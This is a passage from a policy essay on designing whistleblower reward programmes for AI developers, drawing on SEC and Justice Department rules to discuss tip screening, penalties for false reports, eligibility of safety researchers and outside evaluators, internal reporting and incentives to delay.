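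There may be too few people qualified to sort the reports. The SEC staff who do this include lawyers, accountants and specialists in market surveillance. An AI office would also need people who can test models. Developers would like to hire the same people, at salaries few governments could match. Many candidates will have worked for a developer and may still own its shares, so the office would need rules to keep them off cases involving their former employers or those employers' rivals.

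By a rough calculation, the office might need about six specialists to check the 67 tips in the screening example, assuming each technical check takes two specialists two weeks and each specialist works 46 weeks a year. If the number of unsound tips doubled, it would need about ten.

AI could do some of the sorting. The SEC (2026) says it has set up an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, which uses AI to find anomalies and review documents faster. A separate working group on fraud against ordinary investors uses similar tools and has reviewed numerous tips. Its work has led to more than a dozen investigations. Such tools might help the agency keep up with AI-written tips, but the subpoenas Bantz describes show that officials' own analysis can mislead them too. A person should read the underlying evidence before the office contacts a company.

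### Sworn statements and penalties

An office could require each whistleblower to sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the facts in her report are true as far as she knows. An anonymous whistleblower could sign it in front of her lawyer, who would keep it unless a court needed it. The whistleblower should also specify in it which facts she saw herself, which she heard from colleagues and which came from an AI tool. That would make it harder for the contractor to report two missing questions as a missing test, and for the stranger to claim he hadn't known what he was submitting.

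A penalty for lying has to outweigh what the liar hopes to gain. Suppose a forged report has a 5 percent chance of earning $4 million, so it is worth $200,000 on average. If half of all forgers pay a penalty, the penalty must exceed $400,000 to make lying unprofitable. A larger reward would require a larger penalty, and beyond a certain point most people couldn't pay it. The state would then have to rely on prison or on better checks of the reports.

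The penalty should apply only to people who knowingly file false reports. If it applied to every report that turned out to be wrong, an engineer who was 80 percent sure that her company had skipped a test would face a one in five chance of owing $400,000, an expected penalty of $80,000. Officials would receive fewer mistaken reports, but they would also lose most of the reports from people who were probably right but couldn't be certain.

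### Payment only after confirmation

Liars would gain much less if the office paid only after corroborating a report, for example by reproducing a result, finding the same record on the company's servers or questioning another employee. If this reduced the forger's chance of success from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, his lie would be worth $20,000 on average, and a penalty just above $40,000 would be enough to deter him. People would also gain less by exaggerating, because the reward would depend on what officials had confirmed.

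Requiring evidence before paying a reward would leave some honest people with nothing. A company might have deleted the only log, or the only other witness might be too frightened to talk. Officials could keep such a report open and pay later if new evidence appeared. The wait would be hard on someone who had lost her job, so the office might cover her legal costs before deciding on a reward.

Paying only for confirmed reports does little to discourage people who send tips in bulk. Suppose someone uses AI to produce 10,000 tips for 10 cents each, and officials confirm one of them and pay $100,000. The sender profits by $99,000, and officials have to review the other 9,999 tips.

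### Limits on repeat senders

According to its report, the SEC can permanently ban people from its programme if they file three or more frivolous claims for awards. Someone who sends thousands of useless tips but never claims an award wouldn't meet that condition. The SEC banned one person in fiscal 2024 and five in fiscal 2025.

An AI office could apply the rule to tips as well, but it would have to distinguish people who keep sending worthless reports from those who keep reporting a real danger that officials have ignored. A limit on open reports might be safer than a ban. For example, each person could have five reports under review at a time, with an exception for emergencies, and would have to decide which mattered most. People could evade the limit by using false names, so the office would need to verify identities, at least through a lawyer.

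A small fee would also help deter worthless reports, and a reader of Schneier and Sanders' essay suggested a nominal, non-refundable one. At $100 a tip, the two heaviest senders would have owed about $1.2 million in fiscal 2025, and the person with 10,000 AI-written tips would lose about $900,000 instead of making a profit. An engineer with one report would hardly notice the cost. The office could refund her fee if it opened an investigation, and could accept payment through a lawyer to keep her anonymous. It should waive the fee for people who can't afford it.

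In April 2026 the Justice Department launched an initiative that invites data miners to explain how they identify strong cases, according to Bantz. An AI office could similarly ask anyone who relies on public documents how they found the problem and how often the same method had been wrong. A stranger who submitted 200 tips without reading them could not answer those questions.

### Lawyers as gatekeepers

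Lawyers already screen many whistleblowers' claims by deciding which cases to take. A lawyer who earns a share of the reward has reason to turn down hopeless claims. Suppose preparing a report takes $50,000 of her time and she would receive a third of any reward. If the possible reward is $4 million, she should accept a case with at least about a 4 percent chance of success. If it is $300,000, the most that an SEC-style share of California's maximum fine would pay, the chance would have to be at least 50 percent. Small rewards would therefore leave many AI whistleblowers without a lawyer unless they could pay for one themselves.

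A lawyer's choice of cases also depends on the likely payment, which may have little to do with the danger. She might choose a case about a well-documented lie to investors over one about an alarming but disputed claim involving biological weapons, because the first is more likely to pay.

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argues that private lawyers have in effect taken over the sorting of tips. The SEC's small staff received nearly 50 tips every workday in 2021, according to the University of Kansas School of Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022). Using data on every successful whistleblower at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission up to 2020, Platt found that both agencies made twice as many awards to people with lawyers as to people without, as he reports in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Whistleblower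 Industrial Complex* (2022). Corporate Crime Reporter's *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex* recounts his finding that experienced whistleblower lawyers did better than newcomers, and that former SEC lawyers did better than almost anyone.

The SEC, however, said in its 2024 report that its Office of Market Intelligence, which is separate from the whistleblower office, reviews all tips. Both accounts could be true if the staff read every tip but take one more seriously when they recognise the lawyer's name.

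Platt's figures don't prove that the agencies favour these lawyers. The best lawyers can choose the strongest cases and know what evidence investigators need, so they would probably win more awards even if officials never saw their names. Testing for favouritism would require comparing tips of similar quality with and without a well-known lawyer.

Still, a single practice led by a former SEC official, Jordan Thomas, won about 20 percent of all the agency's awards through 2022, according to Schneier and Sanders. City Journal quotes Platt's warning that lawyers can flood agencies with tips in the hope of a large award, or make mediocre tips look compelling. A 2026 opinion article on Mondaq raises a similar concern and recommends lower awards and more openness about how agencies set priorities. AI can now produce the polished complaint that used to require a good lawyer, so officials who can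 no longer judge a tip by its presentation might rely even more on a familiar lawyer's name.

Platt wants the government to reform the programmes and regulate whistleblower lawyers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers’ Role in Whistleblower Programs*. From the beginning, an AI programme could publish how often it investigates tips from people with and without lawyers, and hide the lawyer's name from the staff who first read each tip. It could also pay for an hour of independent legal and technical advice before anyone files a report, which would help the engineer who had looked in the wrong folder.

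The office should also investigate a random sample of rejected tips to find out what its staff are missing. One year's sample might not reveal much. In the original screening example, the staff reject 933 tips, two of which are sound. If the office investigated 100 of those rejected tips, it would have about an 80 percent chance of finding neither sound one. It would have to combine several years of samples to estimate with any confidence how many sound tips it was rejecting.

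## Who may claim, and what they must do first

The people a developer pays to test an AI model are the most likely to know that it is dangerous. Under the SEC's rules, someone with a similar job at a bank, such as a compliance officer or internal auditor, often can't claim an award for what she learns at work, or has to wait four months before reporting it. A legislature that copied these rules for AI could exclude the people best placed to report a dangerous model.

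### Safety researchers

The SEC restricts these awards through its definition of original information. The rule, which appears in eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, disqualifies information that people obtained because they were:

- employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit
- staff of outside firms that a company hires for those tasks or to investigate possible violations
- directors or officers who heard an allegation from someone else, or learned of it through the company's own reporting process
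- accountants performing work that securities law requires of an independent auditor

They can't get around the rule by giving the information to a friend, because the SEC generally won't count it from the friend either.

A compliance officer can claim under three exceptions. The first two apply if she reasonably believes that reporting is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The third applies if she tells her supervisor or certain senior people, such as the chief legal officer, and then waits at least 120 days before going to the SEC.

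It isn't clear which AI staff such a rule would cover. Someone who checks whether the company is following its safety framework looks like a compliance employee, but someone who invents new tests for deception in models probably doesn't, though both might discover the same danger.

There are good reasons to exclude all safety researchers from rewards. Beri and Baker argue that auditors should be paid less because finding violations is already their job, and the same argument applies to safety researchers. A researcher could also hide a result from her managers and report it to the government for a reward. Colleagues bring their worries to the safety team, so its members could claim rewards for problems that other people noticed.

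A fraud usually leaves traces that a bookkeeper or salesperson might see, but only the testers may know that a model failed a test. If the law excludes everyone who knows, the reward can't persuade anyone to report. When a reported danger breaks no law, California's SB 53 protects only safety staff, so a state that combined it with the SEC's exclusion could protect these staff for reporting but deny them a reward.

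Safety researchers can have trouble getting protection too. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that a researcher who raised a danger was just doing her job, and they want the law to protect such "duty speech" explicitly. Their argument is stronger for protection than for rewards, because a researcher shouldn't be fired for doing her job well, but she isn't entitled to $4 million for it.

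The SEC's exceptions would also fit AI badly. If a researcher told her supervisor about a dangerous result on June 1, she would have to wait 120 days, until September 29, but the company might release the model on June 10. The exception for urgent cases covers only financial injury, so a risk of mass deaths would count only because of what it might cost investors. The Justice Department's new fraud programme has similar limits. Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions* mentions exceptions for certain imminent harms, for obstruction and for people who have waited 120 days.

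A better rule for AI would separate people who find dangers from people who receive other people's reports. Those who find a danger could claim a full reward if they had told someone with the power to fix it and the company had done nothing within, say, ten days. They could go to the authorities immediately if a release was due sooner than that or someone was destroying evidence. Those who receive reports, such as staff who run the company's whistleblower hotline, could stay under the stricter rule, because employees won't use a hotline if its operators can profit from their reports.

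### Contractors and outside evaluators

Developers often let outside organisations test a model before release. According to Gitau and colleagues, these evaluators might notice a developer publishing only the favourable results, setting up a test in a way that understates what the model can do, or misleading a regulator about the findings. Many evaluators work under unpaid partnerships, so the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not protect them.

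Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress later added subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled that the law also covered contractors' employees.

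An evaluator who could earn a reward of millions when a model fails has a reason to make it fail. The SEC's rule would exclude staff of a firm hired for compliance work, but it might not exclude an unpaid evaluator. A legislature could instead pay evaluators only for reporting what the developer did with their work. For example, an evaluator would earn nothing for finding that the safeguards failed in 12 of 50 attempts, but could claim a reward for exposing the lie if the developer then told the state that they had never failed.

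Some evaluators may work for the government. The SEC doesn't treat a report as voluntary if the person already had a legal duty to make it, or a contractual duty to an authority to do so. An AI programme could sensibly do the same, since the state would already be paying for the information.

### Foreign staff

Foreigners can usually claim American rewards, as Kim Gwang-ho did in the Hyundai case. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) notes that the SEC pays non-citizens although its statute, unlike the chip bills, doesn't mention them. An AI law should mention them, because a foreign researcher is unlikely to risk her career if her eligibility depends only on an agency's usual practice.

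Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to extend the federal bill's ban on retaliation to immigration status, which the bill doesn't mention.

### People who took part

The people who know most about a violation have often helped to commit it. According to eCFR's *§ 240.21F-16 Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*, the SEC deals with them partly by excluding some sanctions when calculating their awards. It excludes any sanction the whistleblower has to pay, and any sanction on a company whose liability rests mainly on conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated.

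Suppose a product manager orders her staff to skip a safety test and then reports her employer, which pays $10 million. None of that money would count toward her award, so she would get nothing. If a second company had also helped hide the missing results on its own initiative and paid $5 million in the same case, she could still claim $500,000 to $1.5 million.

If an engineer skipped the test on the manager's orders, the whole $10 million would count, though the SEC could reduce her percentage after considering her seniority, whether she knew the conduct was wrong and whether she profited from it.

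The Justice Department is stricter. Its fraud programme, like its corporate one, excludes people who meaningfully participated in the wrongdoing, though A&O Shearman notes an exception for someone "plainly among the least culpable of those involved". In its corporate programme, the department may also refuse to pay a person who managed the staff or offices involved, according to EIN Presswire's *DOJ Launches Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024). People who face prosecution may be able to get a non-prosecution agreement from another part of the department.

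The SEC's approach is probably better for AI. Dozens of people may help train a model that its developer releases unlawfully, and a broad ban on participants could exclude nearly everyone with direct knowledge. Whoever decided to release the model should still be ineligible for a reward.

### Should insiders tell the company first?

Companies would like reward programmes to require staff to report internally before going to the authorities. When the SEC (2010) proposed its rules, it acknowledged that rewards could make companies' own compliance systems less effective. It received more than 240 comment letters and about 1,300 form letters, many of them on this question, and decided to encourage internal reporting but not require it (SEC, 2011).

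An employee who reports internally has 120 days to send the same information to the SEC, which then treats her as having reported on the date of her internal report. Cooley's *Final Whistleblower Rules* explains that she keeps her priority even if someone else's tip starts an investigation in the meantime. If the company investigates and gives its findings to the SEC, she also gets credit for those. The SEC can raise her award percentage for using internal channels, or lower it if she knowingly interfered with them, under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award*.

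Compliance staff benefit less from this. They usually have to wait at least 120 days before going to the SEC, but the earlier date is available only to people who go within 120 days. Under the text of the rules, a compliance officer relying on the waiting period could meet both conditions only by filing on exactly the 120th day.

The encouragement to report internally is also weakest when doing so works best. Suppose a company would have paid a $20 million fine if the SEC had caught it, but pays only $5 million because it confesses after an employee's internal report. The SEC can raise her share to make up for the smaller fine, but only to 30 percent, or $1.5 million. If she had gone straight to the SEC, she could have received $2 million to $6 million. If the company fixes the problem and isn't fined, she gets nothing, though an AI programme with its own budget could pay her a fixed sum.

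The Justice Department also gives companies a reason to act on internal reports. A company may qualify for a declination, a decision not to prosecute, if it reports itself within 120 days of hearing from an internal whistleblower and, according to the department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*, before the department contacts it. It can qualify even if the whistleblower has already gone to the department, according to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants in Latest*.

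Debevoise argues that the programme makes companies and employees race to report first. But an employee has less reason to race than the company does, because the revised policy lets her report internally first, then wait up to 120 days to go to the department without losing her place (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

For AI, 120 days is too long for a company to decide whether to report itself. A leniency period of that length would undermine California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A legislature could instead give the company 15 days to report itself, and preserve the employee's priority until those 15 days ended or the model was released, whichever came first.

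| Rule on internal reporting | Advantage | Problem for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Require it | The company can fix a danger quickly or correct an honest mistake | Warns a company that is hiding the danger, and may reveal who knows |
| Reward it | The insider can choose the safer route | Worth little under a percentage scheme if the report prevents a fine |
| Ignore it | Simple, and suits cases where managers already know | Gives staff no financial reason to let the company act first |

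The choice depends partly on how well AI companies handle concerns, which outsiders know little about. By mid-2025, only OpenAI among six leading developers had published its internal whistleblowing policy, and it did so after the public dispute over its exit agreements. Some insiders at AI companies said they didn't understand or trust the channels they had for raising concerns. A legislature can't assume that an unpublished policy works well, though it may.

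SB 53 now requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously and to update them every month, according to Cleary Gottlieb. If a model's release is ten days away, the first update could arrive after the model is public. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the channel, independently of executives and company lawyers, and that directors see the reports and responses every quarter.

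Data from the SEC's programme indicate that about three quarters of award recipients first tried to raise the problem internally, so the prospect of an award doesn't stop people from going to their employer. The figure doesn't measure how often internal reporting works, because a person whose company fixed the problem would rarely have gone on to win an award. Rewarding internal reports without requiring them seems the best choice for AI, since an insider is more likely than a legislature to know whether her managers will listen.

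### Waiting for a larger fine

Suppose a Californian developer skips the same required test on a new model every three months, and a court would fine it the maximum $1 million each time. A programme with no minimum sanction for awards pays 30 percent of the fine to a whistleblower who reports promptly. If the whistleblower delays unreasonably, the programme cuts the share to 10 percent, the lowest the SEC can pay a sole claimant.

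| Tests skipped before the report | Total fine | Reward at 30 percent | Reward at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $2 million | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 | $3 million | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 | $4 million | $1.2 million | $400,000 |

If officials didn't notice the delay, an engineer who waited for the fourth violation would earn $900,000 more than if she had reported the first. Even if they noticed and cut her award as much as possible, she would still earn $100,000 more. A cut from 30 to 10 percent can't remove the incentive to wait once the fine has more than tripled. Adding the SEC's $1 million threshold would strengthen that incentive, because she would then earn nothing for reporting the first violation alone.

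When assessing a delay, the SEC considers whether the whistleblower knew the facts and failed to act, whether she came forward only after hearing about an investigation, and whether she had a good reason to wait. She can also lose the presumption that a smaller award will be the full 30 percent if she delays. National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has adopted a similar presumption, which took effect on October 16, 2026. The commission expects it to apply to about 82 percent of successful claims.

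The risk that someone else will report first also discourages waiting. Let s be the chance of that before the next violation, and assume the loser of the race gets nothing. After k violations, the engineer can have a reward in proportion to k now, or a 1 − s chance of one in proportion to k + 1. Waiting pays on average if

(1 − s)(k + 1) > k, or k < (1 − s) ÷ s

If s is 25 percent, the right-hand side is 3, so she gains by waiting until the third violation. If s is 50 percent, the right-hand side is 1, so she gains nothing by waiting past the first violation. First-reporter priority therefore works well when many people know about a violation but badly when only a few do, as is common with sensitive tests.

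Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a whistleblower who wasn't the first to report can still claim part of an SEC award if their information materially adds to what the agency has. Splitting the award weakens the incentive to report first, but gives colleagues a reason to supply missing evidence. The SEC can also pay more to a whistleblower who encouraged others to help.

Paying part of the reward early is another possible remedy. Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026) describes the Justice Department's fraud payments as a way to encourage prompt reports. But an early payment discourages waiting only if the whistleblower loses it by waiting. A fixed $30,000 wouldn't outweigh the $300,000 that the engineer gains from each further violation. An AI programme might pay $400,000 to anyone who reports within two weeks of finding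 the evidence, and nothing extra to those who report later. Company access logs could often show when the engineer first opened the file.

The simplest solution is to stop the reward from growing. If the state based it on the violations that had occurred when the engineer first had good evidence, she would earn $300,000 whether she reported in January or October. Fixed awards based on the harm a model could cause would do the same.

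### Proving a case without spreading secrets

A whistleblower needs evidence, but taking too much could harm both her claim and the public. The SEC won't count information toward an award if a US court finds that she broke criminal law to obtain it. Copying a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could expose her employer's most valuable secret to thieves, and anyone who obtained the weights might be able to run the model without its safeguards.

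She seldom needs to take the weights. If she gives officials the model's version, the date of the test and the name of the log, they can demand the originals and repeat the test on the company's computers. She could also submit a hash, a short code computed from the log that changes if anyone edits the file. If the company later produced a log with a different hash, investigators would know to look for another version. But they couldn't be sure that hers was the real one, since she might have computed the hash from a forgery.

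Dangerous technical details need more care. An engineer who finds that a model explains how to make a virus more contagious shouldn't paste its answer into a web form. She could describe it in general terms ("correct instructions for a step that amateurs usually get wrong") and keep the transcript on company systems until officials arrange a secure way to receive it. Only a few specialists should then see it. If she isn't sure that a result is dangerous, she could anonymously consult independent experts through Third Opinion, without revealing confidential information. Ganz and Koch mention this service, which Koch's organisation runs.

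eCFR's *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* bans the use of confidentiality agreements to block reports. This SEC rule covers only securities violations, so an AI programme would need its own version.

### Anonymous filing through a lawyer

To report to the SEC anonymously and claim an award, a whistleblower must have a lawyer, and the SEC must receive the lawyer's name and contact details. The lawyer checks her identity and keeps a form that she has signed under penalty of perjury. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.21F–9 Procedures for submitting original information* (2024), she must agree in advance that the lawyer will hand over the form within seven days if the SEC suspects a deliberate lie and requests it. She must also reveal her identity before she can collect any money.

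The lawyer therefore keeps her name from officials only while they investigate. The SEC promises not to publish information that could identify her, with exceptions that FindLaw reproduces. The agency may have to disclose such information to a defendant in court. It may also share it with other authorities, but only American ones are bound by the same duty of confidentiality.

Under the SEC's procedure, the lawyer also certifies that she has reviewed the whole report for accuracy. An AI whistleblower could therefore have to show a lawyer instructions for making a weapon. The law should let the lawyer certify only the client's identity and the general description, and leave the technical material to officials.

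An insider can also lose her claim by approaching the wrong person first. The SEC generally requires her to file its official form within 30 days of first providing the information, though it excuses someone who didn't know this and filed within 30 days of finding out. *Whistleblower Says SEC Rule Shift Cost Him Bounty* (Foretek, 2026) describes an anonymous tipster who was seeking an award although he hadn't taken his information directly to the agency, and the appeal judges appeared split. AI insiders could easily make the same mistake, because they might reasonably go first to a state attorney general, a federal department or a member of Congress. An AI law should preserve their claim in each of these cases.

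### Candour in safety teams

Companies worry that rewards would make safety teams less open. Researchers find dangers partly by sharing suspicions, some of which turn out to be wrong. A researcher who thinks a colleague could earn $4 million by reporting her alarming message might telephone instead of writing, or keep the suspicion to herself. Debevoise warns that large, visible awards may make it harder to persuade employees to use internal channels. The firm advises companies, but its prediction is plausible.

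How much this matters depends on what a company does with the dangers its staff find. Suppose a safety team finds 100 problems a year and the company fixes 90. If rewards make the team more guarded and it finds only 90, the company fixes 81 and ignores nine. Even if whistleblowers expose all nine and the authorities get them fixed, the total fixed is still 90, the same as without rewards.

At a company that fixes only 50 of the 100, the same loss of candour leaves 45 fixed and 45 ignored. The public would then be better off if whistleblowers got just six of the ignored 45 fixed.

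Paying for evidence rather than opinions would also limit the damage to candour, because a colleague's worried message would not earn a reward. The threat of outside reports may improve internal discussion, because managers have more reason to respond. Debevoise advises its clients to investigate complaints promptly and, when appropriate, to explain their decisions to the person who complained.

No study has measured how rewards affect candour in AI safety teams. Developers that want lawmakers to take seriously the concern that rewards reduce candour could publish how many safety problems their staff raise each year and how many they fix.
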